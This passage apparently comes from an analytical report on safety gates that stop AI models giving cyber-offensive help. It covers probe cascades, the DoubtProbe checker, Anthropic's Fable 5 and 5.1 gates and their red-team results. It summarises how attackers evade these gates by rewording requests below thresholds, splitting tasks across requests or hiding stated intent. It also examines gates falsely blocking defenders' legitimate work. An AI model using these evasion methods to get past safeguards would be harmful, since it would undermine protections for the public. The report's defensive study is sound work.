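Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so training doesn't penalize the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. On the fixed set of jailbreaks, the averaging and the weighting each reduced misses, and using both reduced them most.

### A probe in front of a stronger classifier

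The exchange classifier added 50 percent more computation than the two separate classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade. A smaller exchange classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10 percent of them to a larger one. Because the smaller classifier ran on all traffic, it still accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's computation. The final version replaced it with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation.

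Exchanges that the probe scores above a low threshold also go to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final decision depends on a weighted sum of the raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

This combines scores rather than verdicts, so it can benefit from uncorrelated errors. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier were trained on examples from the same source, and the probe's training labels came from another language-model classifier. Even so, on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together also missed fewer attacks than the two language-model classifiers together, when all systems refused ordinary conversations at the same rate. The team chose the weights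 for each pair on the same test data, which probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they are.

The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Computation | High-risk attacks found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
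| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it cut computation by a factor of about eight compared with the cascade that had none. Attackers had the lowest success rate against this final system, but one success is too few to show that it was safer than the previous two. Together, the three systems that judge the whole exchange had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. The testing campaigns also differed, because the team changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions.

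The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the system running in the background. The published rate for the original 2025 system was much higher, at 0.38 percent, but the team's own version of that design refused only 0.073 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came before the probe was added, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. These rates include correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused must be somewhat lower.

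Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But researchers have defeated layered safeguards, including an earlier version of this system.

Even when an attack gets through, a layer that forces attackers to disguise their requests can make the answers less useful. The size of the loss varies widely. The team measured how two disguises of the kind used against the older system affected Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other.

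These numbers do not apply to cybersecurity. The system's training examples and target questions concern weapons that few ordinary conversations touch on. If one in 1,000 exchanges did, and all the refusals fell on those exchanges, a 0.05 percent refusal rate would mean that the system refused half of them. The paper also mentions, without figures, that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. The equivalent error in a cyber gate would be blocking defenders' legitimate requests.

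The stronger classifier in a cascade judges only what the probe escalates, so a request reworded enough to score below the first threshold never reaches it. The system above escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic and refused 0.05 percent, so its second stage cleared more than 99 percent of escalated exchanges. Google's experimental cascade for Gemini and the two-stage gate on Claude Fable 5 can miss reworded requests in the same way. Developers can lower the first threshold, but in cybersecurity this would send much of the defenders' work to the second stage and make its false blocks matter more.

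### A structural check beside a semantic one

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *DoubtProbe*, a system whose two layers look for different signs of misuse. Despite its name, it gives prompts to a separate language model instead of using a probe (a classifier on activations), so it also works when the protected model's activations are unavailable.

Either branch can block a request. In the semantic branch, the language model judges whether the request is harmful. In the structural branch, the model turns the request into a structured outline, reconstructs the request from the outline alone, and compares the result with the original. If important content is missing, the branch treats the request as suspicious, on the theory that an attacker has arranged the content to be hard to recognize.

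The team tested each branch alone and both together, with Qwen2.5-72B as the language model. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer. The first two columns are averages over several test sets, and the other three are for particular kinds of attack.

| Version | Attack success | False blocks | Attacks built from code | Fluent attacks refined by a model | Role-play attacks |
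|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 23.7% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 45.1% | 42.8% |
| Structural branch | 10.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Semantic branch | 6.0% | 1.3% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 32.6% |
| Both | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 24.9% |

The structural branch stopped nearly all the attacks built from code but few of the fluent ones, and the semantic branch was much better at stopping the fluent ones. Adding the structural branch to the semantic one cut average attack success from 6.0 to 3.3 percent and raised false blocks from 1.3 to 1.9 percent. If the branches' false blocks had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 2.9 percent. The two branches work well together in a gate where either layer may block, because they miss different attacks and many of their false blocks fall on the same requests.

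Part of the reported gain from combining the two branches against role-play attacks must come from variation between runs. The structural branch alone reduced the attacks' success rate by only 0.5 percentage points, yet adding it to the semantic branch seems to have reduced the rate by 7.7 points. If the branches and the protected model had responded identically in every run, the success rate with both branches could not have been below 32.1 percent.

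Attackers who adapt to the defence also succeed more often than these fixed prompts. Yin and colleagues ran three automated attack programs that revised their prompts in response to the system's behaviour. Given 100 harmful goals each, the programs succeeded 4, 10 and 22 percent of the time. The false-block rate depends on the language model that runs the checks. With the same instructions, Llama-3.1-70B had a rate of 4.6 percent, more than twice Qwen's.

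The harmless test prompts were 805 everyday instructions and 775 that sound suspicious but are innocent, with no dedicated set of legitimate security requests. The structural branch could have particular trouble with such requests. For example, an incident responder's log may contain thousands of lines, and an outline would omit most of them. The comparison might then flag the request as concealing something. A test with real logs and malware reports would show whether this happens.

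DoubtProbe increased response time by only 5 percent in a small timing test, because its checks run while the protected model writes its answer. But the checks need several calls to a large language model for every request, so they use far more computation than a probe. A developer could run them only on requests that a probe has already flagged, but then they would not catch anything the probe missed.

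### Responses short of a block

All the systems above either let an exchange continue or stop it. Escalation avoids blocking on the first layer's result alone, but the system still has to handle requests that remain doubtful after the last layer. Besides allowing or blocking them, it could send them to a weaker model, give a narrower answer, hold them for review or monitor the account's later activity.

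A simple calculation shows when such a response is better than a full answer or a block. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm done if an attacker gets a full answer, and L the loss if a legitimate user gets none. Suppose a response prevents a share h of the harm and removes a share u of the usefulness. Its expected cost is

p · H · (1 − h) + (1 − p) · L · u

Both h and u are 0 for a full answer and 1 for a block. A partial response with equal h and u is never better than both of these options, because its loss lies between theirs. A partial response can be the best choice only if h is greater than u, meaning that it hinders attackers more than defenders.

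In the earlier example, 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and 50 of them are attackers. Let L be the harm of one false block. If one full answer to an attacker does 19 times as much harm, answering everyone and blocking everyone each do a total harm of 950L. A response that prevents 70 percent of the harm from attackers but removes 30 percent of the usefulness for everyone else reduces the total to 570L. With these invented values, this partial response is the best of the three whenever the chance that a sender is an attacker is between about 2 and 11 percent.

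Fallback to a weaker model reduces capability equally for everyone, so its value depends on the task. A weaker model may produce a good timeline from an attacker's log but fail to write a difficult exploit. In that case, fallback hinders the attacker much more than the incident responder. It is a poor compromise for a researcher who needs the stronger model to confirm a flaw, and it prevents little harm if the weaker model can do what the attacker wants.

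**A narrower answer** can withhold part of what the user asked for instead of all of it. For example, the model could explain a flaw, estimate its severity and suggest a repair without writing a working exploit. This gives most people who maintain software what they need, but it is less useful to penetration testers and to researchers who have to demonstrate that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The system must also judge which details would help an attacker, which may be as difficult as the original classification.

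**Delayed review** can happen before or after the model answers. A person who reviews a request before the answer can ask for more information, but the wait could make the answer useless during an active intrusion. It also takes a lot of work. In the earlier example with 100,000 security requests, the selected Gemini probe flagged about 6,760, which would take more than 560 hours to review at five minutes each. Review after the answer barely delays legitimate users, but it can't undo harm from the first answer. It is more suitable when an attacker needs many answers and the developer can stop the later ones.

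**Account-level monitoring** adds information that no single request contains. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts against the two independent layers from the start of this section, which together miss 4 percent. If the attempts are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. But the layers will block about 48 of the 50, and that many blocks on one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single block.

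Unfortunately, a malware analyst can produce a similar series. Combining n requests from one account increases the separation between attackers and legitimate users from d to

d · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is now the correlation between the scores of requests from the same account. If d is 0.5, combining 20 independent requests raises the separation to 2.2. But an analyst works on malware all day, so the requests are likely to get similar scores for the same mistaken reason. With a correlation of 0.5, the separation reaches only 0.7, and no number of further requests can raise it much above that.

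A mistake also has greater consequences, because restricting an account affects everything its owner does, much like the persistent flags that Codex users complained about. Attackers can weaken account-level monitoring by spreading their requests over several accounts, while a company's security team usually has good reasons to keep using the same one.

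## How has Anthropic's deployed cyber gate balanced the two errors?

Anthropic began 2026 by monitoring its models for cyber misuse and started blocking it in April. The company blocked far more on Fable 5 in June, then loosened the gate somewhat for Fable 5.1 in September. It has published detailed results on how hard the gate is to break, but much less on how often it stops legitimate security work.

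### From detection to blocking

In February, Carlini and colleagues announced probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6. The probes measured the model's activations as it wrote its answer, and Anthropic's staff used them to help find misuse. The team had just used the same model to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, so it had direct evidence of what an attacker might do. A false alarm from a monitoring probe mostly takes up a reviewer's time, because the user already has the answer. With real-time blocking, a false alarm denies the user that answer, and the team said it wanted to work with security researchers on the friction this would cause.

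Anthropic introduced real-time blocking with Opus 4.7 in April. It later tested this gate with an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that tried to get the target model to complete short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57 percent with the next version, Opus 4.8.

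Some of these tasks were simple or dual-use, so Anthropic may not have intended the April gate to stop all of them. But the gate still made both errors. It let a persistent attacker finish most of the tasks, and it interrupted legitimate work, as the April complaints from Claude Code users show.

### The two stages on Fable 5

Fable 5 came out in June with the two-stage gate described earlier, a probe followed by a second classifier. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

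In its account of the training data, Anthropic mentions only harmful examples. It doesn't say whether the classifiers also learned from hard negatives, such as incident logs or malware reports, although Kale and Vishwanath found that matched harmless examples greatly reduced false alarms in a related task. The emphasis on long agentic tasks could also affect defenders, since reviewing a large log with an agent is a long task full of attack traces.

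What happens after a block depends on how the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming that model. Developers who build Claude into their own software through the Messages API get no automatic fallback by default. The gate blocks the request and returns a reason with a category, and the developer can write code to retry, send the request to another model or opt in to automatic fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and nobody can turn it off.

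The same false block can therefore give an analyst a somewhat worse answer in the app but completely stop an automated process on the API. However, the API's labelled reasons let security teams count the gate's blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

How much quality an analyst loses when a request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. For building exploits, the fallback is close to a block. When Anthropic had models build exploits for known flaws in Firefox, the model behind Fable 5, run without safeguards, succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent.

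### What Anthropic wants the gate to stop

In July Anthropic published its policy for the gate. The prohibited category contains work that Anthropic believes helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware, programs that destroy data, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development and attacks on the internet's basic infrastructure. The high-risk dual-use category includes penetration testing, exploit development and security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems.

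Fable 5's gate is supposed to block both categories for the general public, so the difference between them matters only for users Anthropic can verify. The boundary isn't sharp. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but still prohibits them because they are very harmful and common in real attacks.

The policy on finding vulnerabilities was harder to apply. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, and to let it find the rest. But a user who asks for a code review usually doesn't know what flaws the code contains, and the gate can't detect them before the model has looked. Even a classifier that scored the finished answer would need information about which flaws other models can find. The gate must have relied on a rougher sign, such as how advanced the request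 or the answer appeared.

Low-risk dual-use work, such as easy vulnerability finding and scans of publicly accessible systems, was supposed to pass more often. Anthropic wrote that it expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin.

### The case for a wide safety margin

A safety margin is a threshold set low enough that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Its main purpose is to make rewording harder. Suppose a harmful request has a score of s and the gate blocks everything above a threshold τ. A rewording gets the request through if it lowers the score by at least s − τ. If the developer lowers the threshold by a margin m, the rewording has to lower the score by at least

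s − τ + m

In return, the gate also blocks every legitimate request that scores between τ − m and τ.

In an invented example, if a harmful request scores 6 and the threshold is 5, a rewording that lowers the score by 1 point is enough to pass. Lowering the threshold to 3 means the attacker has to lower the score by 3 points, but it also blocks a malware analyst whose request scores 4. The lower threshold works well if most legitimate requests score far below most attacks, but badly if defenders' requests score higher than reworded attacks, as in the earlier two-input example.

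Anthropic also argues for a wide margin because many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the gate, and with a wide margin, the requests just past it were probably harmless anyway. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

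In its launch announcement, Anthropic argued that conservative safeguards let it release the model safely and quickly, and it promised to reduce false positives afterwards. The alternative was to release the model later or to fewer people. Anthropic expected determined attackers because criminals can make money from the model's abilities. It also argued that a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. Opus 4.8 was already available, so a defender who received a fallback answer in the app was at least no worse off than before the launch. Anthropic defended its broad biology classifiers on similar grounds, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic.

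Critics reply that the burden falls on the people a strong security model could help most. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by a cloud storage company, complains that the classifier "doesn't know you're a defender, it only sees a security task". Katie Moussouris of Luta Security made a similar objection when the gate began to interrupt routine debugging. Being no worse off than before does little for these users if attackers are getting better tools elsewhere.

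Deciding between the two positions would require comparing the harm the margin prevents with the work it stops. At launch, Anthropic published many results on attempts to break the cyber gate but no false-block rate for legitimate security work. The nearest figure in Anthropic's system card is an over-refusal rate of 0.01 percent for Fable 5 on the API, from a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. That test counts requests the model declined to engage with, so an answer from the fallback model would probably not count as a refusal.

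### What "under 5 percent" measures

At launch, Anthropic also reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. As Box points out, security teams' sessions are not representative, so their rate could be far higher.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sessions involve security work. If the safeguards trigger in all 20 and in 29 of the other 980, the overall rate is 4.9 percent, even though every security session was interrupted. In general, the rate among security sessions could be as high as the overall rate divided by the share of sessions that involve security work, up to 100 percent. An overall rate of 5 percent therefore rules out a rate above 50 percent among security sessions only if at least a tenth of all sessions involve security work.

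The 5 percent also covers the classifiers for biology, chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), not just the cyber gate. It includes correct blocks as well as false ones. It comes from early data, before Anthropic added a classifier in July that flags harmless coding requests more often.

Some evidence suggests that the triggers fell heavily on defenders. The safeguards blocked most of Cisco Talos's attempts at a log review, and Box cites a researcher at SANS, a security training organization, whose requests for incident response and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8. Neither case is a representative sample, and both are compatible with an overall trigger rate below 5 percent.

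### Attempts to break the gate

Anthropic concluded before the launch, based partly on outside tests, that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The most important distinction in these tests is between a jailbreak that works for one task and a universal one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks.

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours, later some multi-step work, no reliable completion of long tasks |
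| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Several days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Not given | None, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
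| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

Attempts succeeded on 57 percent of tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5, which is strong evidence that the new gate stops much more. Weaker models could usually complete the same tasks, so the failures were most likely due to the safeguards rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Anthropic considers the 5 percent a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

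The outside results only partly fit the company's description. The unnamed partner found that no public jailbreak worked on single harmful requests, but within hours the UK institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed one that did. The results probably differ because the institute's testers designed an attack for this gate instead of reusing a known one. After two more days, they sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task. "Extremely difficult" therefore fairly describes completing a long attack, but not getting an answer to a single question. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers needed does not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

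Much of the other testing probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Participants in the bug bounties, which pay people to find weaknesses, had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public bounty and most of the tests by outside companies targeted Opus 4.8 with a similar gate. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so those tests used a different probe from the one that protects Fable 5.

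### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for about 18 days

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was prompted partly by a reported miss by the gate, not by its false blocks. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's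 letter gave no specific details of its concern. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer cyber safeguards, so the government may have been worried about more than the gate.

Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a withdrawal. It reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release new ones. It also mentioned in the statement that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The gate had drawn criticism for both errors within three days of its launch.

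Anthropic then trained another classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and does not show how well the gate handles others. The new classifier also caused the extra false blocks in routine coding that Moussouris criticized. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

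Anthropic described the behaviour in the Amazon report as routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin. If that is right, the company accepted more false blocks in July to correct a miss it considered nearly harmless. The main benefit was that the government allowed the model back on the market, which also mattered to defenders, who could not use it while it was withdrawn.

### The revised gate on Fable 5.1

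In September, Anthropic changed the rule on finding vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 may now help any user look for flaws in source code, the code people write. Its gate still blocks searching for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

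| Activity by an unverified user | Fable 5, July policy | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, such as ransomware | Block | Block |
| Exploit development, penetration testing | Block | Block |
| Finding flaws in source code | Block if other models couldn't find them; otherwise allow, with many blocks in practice | Allow |
| Finding flaws in compiled binaries | No separate rule | Block |
| Log analysis, patching, incident response | Allow, with false blocks | Allow, with fewer false blocks |

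At verified access levels, the gate can open for some of the high-risk work in the second row, while prohibited uses remain off limits.

The new rule is easier to apply than the old one because a classifier can distinguish source code from a binary by its form, but it can't predict how hard a flaw will be to find. The rule is still only a proxy for the user's purpose. An attacker can read the source code of any open-source program, and a defender may have to examine a purchased product that the manufacturer supplies only as a binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in binaries.

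The card includes a test for each error. To measure misses, Anthropic ran the classifiers on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories. They flagged essentially all of them, which the company calls full saturation, so the test can't distinguish a good gate from a better one. Schwarz's probes also did very well on a broad test before failing on matched pairs.

To measure how the gate handles vulnerability finding, Anthropic had a language model grade real requests that had come through its monitoring probes. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive requests than Fable 5, and about as few as Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a less cautious gate. If the monitoring probes selected the sample, it would lack harmful requests that those probes overlook, and the test would underestimate how many harmful requests the gate misses.

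Anthropic also tested how often its models block general defensive work. It sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. This block rate is a far more relevant measure than the share of all sessions blocked, because it covers only legitimate security work. But it probably leaves out the hardest cases. A session that mixes defence with exploit testing may not count as purely defensive, and defenders whose work Opus 4.7 often blocked may have moved to other models.

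Anthropic deliberately kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Anthropic is keeping that margin while it works on the classifiers' robustness and false positives. Flagged cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, although requests that set off Fable 5's biology classifiers already went to Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that Opus 5, without safeguards, built working exploits in 52.4 percent of the Firefox trials, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8.

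### Did fewer false blocks mean more misses?

On Anthropic's internal test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust against an automated attacker as Fable 5. Anthropic had revised the test since June, so it ran both models again. The tasks covered ransomware, data theft, exploitation of known vulnerabilities, control of compromised machines and self-replicating programs. They did not include finding unknown flaws in source code, so the test could not measure what Anthropic gave up by allowing it. The result suggests that Anthropic could reduce false blocks without weakening the gate against the worst uses. If so, better classifiers could have avoided some of the false blocks at launch without reducing security.

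Three outside companies also tried to break the new gate. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which also ran the bug bounties, used its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. In another 24 scenarios with vulnerable code, Gray Swan's attacker got the model to identify flaws, which the policy now permits, but not to write a working exploit.

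Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was ordinary repair work. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 had answered requests that the policy allows and that did not reveal the overall goal. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

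These four cases are hard to classify as errors of the gate. A defender might have made any of these requests, so a stricter gate would also have blocked defenders. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, but the card reports no test of this. If Anthropic is right, a stricter gate would have prevented little harm. If not, Fable 5.1 gave help with the exploits that less capable models could not have given, and this could not have been detected from the individual requests.

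Anthropic's main conclusion from the tests is that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on a scale that the company drafted in July. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it requires and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of what the gate was supposed to block. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before it became public in 2021 would have rated high, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

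This is a reasonable way to rank misses by harm, but it doesn't count them. A gate could let through many requests it should block without a single critical jailbreak. The ratings also depend on what competing models can do, so a miss can be rated less serious over time even if the gate doesn't improve.

### What general users could do by October

Anthropic's October 2026 guidance for its generally available models still allows users to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Anthropic says all users can also review code for security, model threats, patch known problems and sort security alerts. Customers on the Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest fixes.

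In the same guidance, Anthropic warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. In July, it had listed malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign and wrote that any blocks of such work were likely to be false positives. Either the company has since become stricter about malware, or it now expects these false positives and warns users in advance. It advises professionals whose work the gate blocks to apply for verified access, which now has three tiers.

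## Should the gate judge the wording, the task or the user?

A gate can judge the wording of a request, the task or the user. Wording is the easiest to score and the easiest for an attacker to change. Judging the task means asking what the answer would enable someone to do. An attacker who rewords a request for an exploit still needs the exploit, so rewording helps less if the gate responds to the task itself. But a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. In that case, the developer has to check the user outside the conversation, for example with identity documents or company records.

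### Five ratings for a task

The most detailed public proposal for judging the task is *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, by Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026). Most of the team works at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, so the framework's likely users are also Irregular's potential customers. The UK AI Security Institute partly funded the work.

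Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and rated them. They then looked for pairs of prompts that had the same ratings but that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and used these pairs to revise the ratings. They ended up with five:

- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack's work that a full answer would do. It has four levels. Scanning code for common flaws is a minimal contribution, writing exploits for those flaws is a meaningful one, and also finding targets and attacking them is close to full automation.
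- **Offensive risk** is the harm to expect if the user is an attacker. Its five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, depend on how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how soon someone would notice.
- **Technical complexity** is the expertise the answer demonstrates, in four levels from that of a layperson to that of a specialist with more than ten years' experience.
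- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the user's security, in four levels from negligible to essential.
- **Expected frequency among legitimate users** has five levels, from almost never to routine.

These levels can be combined in 1,600 ways, and a refusal policy allows some combinations and refuses the rest. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies but don't recommend one, because the choice depends on how much risk a developer will accept.

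In simplified form, the ratings estimate two quantities:

offensive utility ≈ (increase in the chance that an attack succeeds) × (harm if it does)

defensive value ≈ (benefit of one answer) × (how often legitimate users need it)

Contribution and complexity together determine the increase in the first line, because help with a task an attacker could easily do alone adds little. Complexity also affects the second line, because less experienced defenders couldn't do a difficult task without the model.

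The first quantity applies to a single answer and the second to all legitimate users together. The framework has no rating for how often attackers make a request, so a request gets the same ratings whether 50 or 500 of the 1,000 people who send it are attackers. Linder and colleagues list this frequency as a possible addition.

### Malware analysis and a working exploit

Suppose one user asks for an analysis of malware found on their own server, and another asks for a working exploit for a known flaw. The paper doesn't rate either request, so the ratings below are inferred from its definitions.

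| Rating | Analysis of malware | Working exploit for a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium or high, depending on the flaw |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner (3–10 years) | Practitioner or expert |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Occasional |

The two requests differ most in contribution and risk. The malware already exists, and an explanation of it mainly helps people detect and remove it. The exploit is the main technical component of an attack, although the attacker still has to find a target. It also has a narrower benefit for defenders, because it shows whether one flaw is dangerous. The requests differ little in complexity, since both take considerable skill.

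The strictest of the three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so the model analyzes the malware but doesn't write the exploit. Of the rating combinations the paper lists, the two closest to the exploit request both have medium risk. The most permissive policy allows them, and the other two refuse them. Whether the model writes a medium-risk exploit therefore depends on the developer's policy, but all three policies allow the malware analysis.

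Neither set of ratings depends on whether the users are telling the truth. If the malware came from someone else's server, explaining it would still contribute little to an attack. The malware's creator might request an analysis to learn how defenders would detect it, so the contribution may be minimal rather than none.

### Why the framework ignores stated intent

The experts ignored what users said about their purpose, because attackers can hide it. The paper's example is a request to collect files containing passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused when the request opened with a statement of malicious intent, but complied when the opening was different. The requested actions were identical, so the experts' ratings apply to both versions. The example is a single pair of prompts tested on unnamed models, so it shows that the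 problem exists but not how common it is.

Ignoring stated intent would also remove a penalty on honest users. In the student competition, models refused prompts more often when they mentioned authorization.

But some statements of intent are more reliable than others. Attackers and defenders both have a reason to claim permission, while few honest users say they are planning a crime. An admission of malicious intent is therefore good evidence of harm, although an attacker can easily leave it out. Anthropic treats it as such and prohibits requests that include one, even from its most trusted users.

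Technical context still counts in the framework. The paper compares two similar requests about making software start automatically, one for a Cisco network device and one for a Windows computer. Three established attack classifications put both requests in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request as riskier, partly because such devices have weaker intruder detection. They also expect fewer legitimate users to need it.

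### From ratings to a working gate

The framework describes a policy, but a developer still needs a classifier to apply it. Linder and colleagues relied on experts, who sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Linder and colleagues also call the frequency ratings highly subjective, because experts base them on their own careers. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgment "rather than objective measurement".

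The team hasn't tested an automatic version, so its false-block and miss rates can't be compared with those of existing gates. A probe trained to predict the five ratings could learn the same shortcuts as a probe trained on two labels.

Attackers can also divide a task into requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a case where judging prompts one at a time was not enough. They recommend further safeguards that evaluate a user's requests together, and suggest tiers of access for users who have verified their identity.

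### What verification can add

In the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests for an exploit, 50 come from attackers, and one miss does as much harm as 19 false blocks. Blocking everyone causes 950 false blocks, and answering everyone causes 50 misses, which do the same total harm.

Suppose a verification programme approves 760 of the 950 legitimate users and 2 of the attackers. If the gate answers only approved users, it makes 190 false blocks and 2 misses. Since each miss does as much harm as 19 false blocks, the total harm equals 190 + 2 × 19 = 228 false blocks, which is lower than any classifier that scores only the text could achieve.

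Legitimate users without approval are worse off in one respect. Their group now has 238 people, 48 of them attackers, so the share of attackers has risen from 5 to 20 percent. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to block them than it had before the programme.

### Who can get verified access

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has two, and is now part of a security product line called Daybreak.

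| Tier | Who may apply | Main work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability validation |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
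| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adult individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, patch validation |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development |

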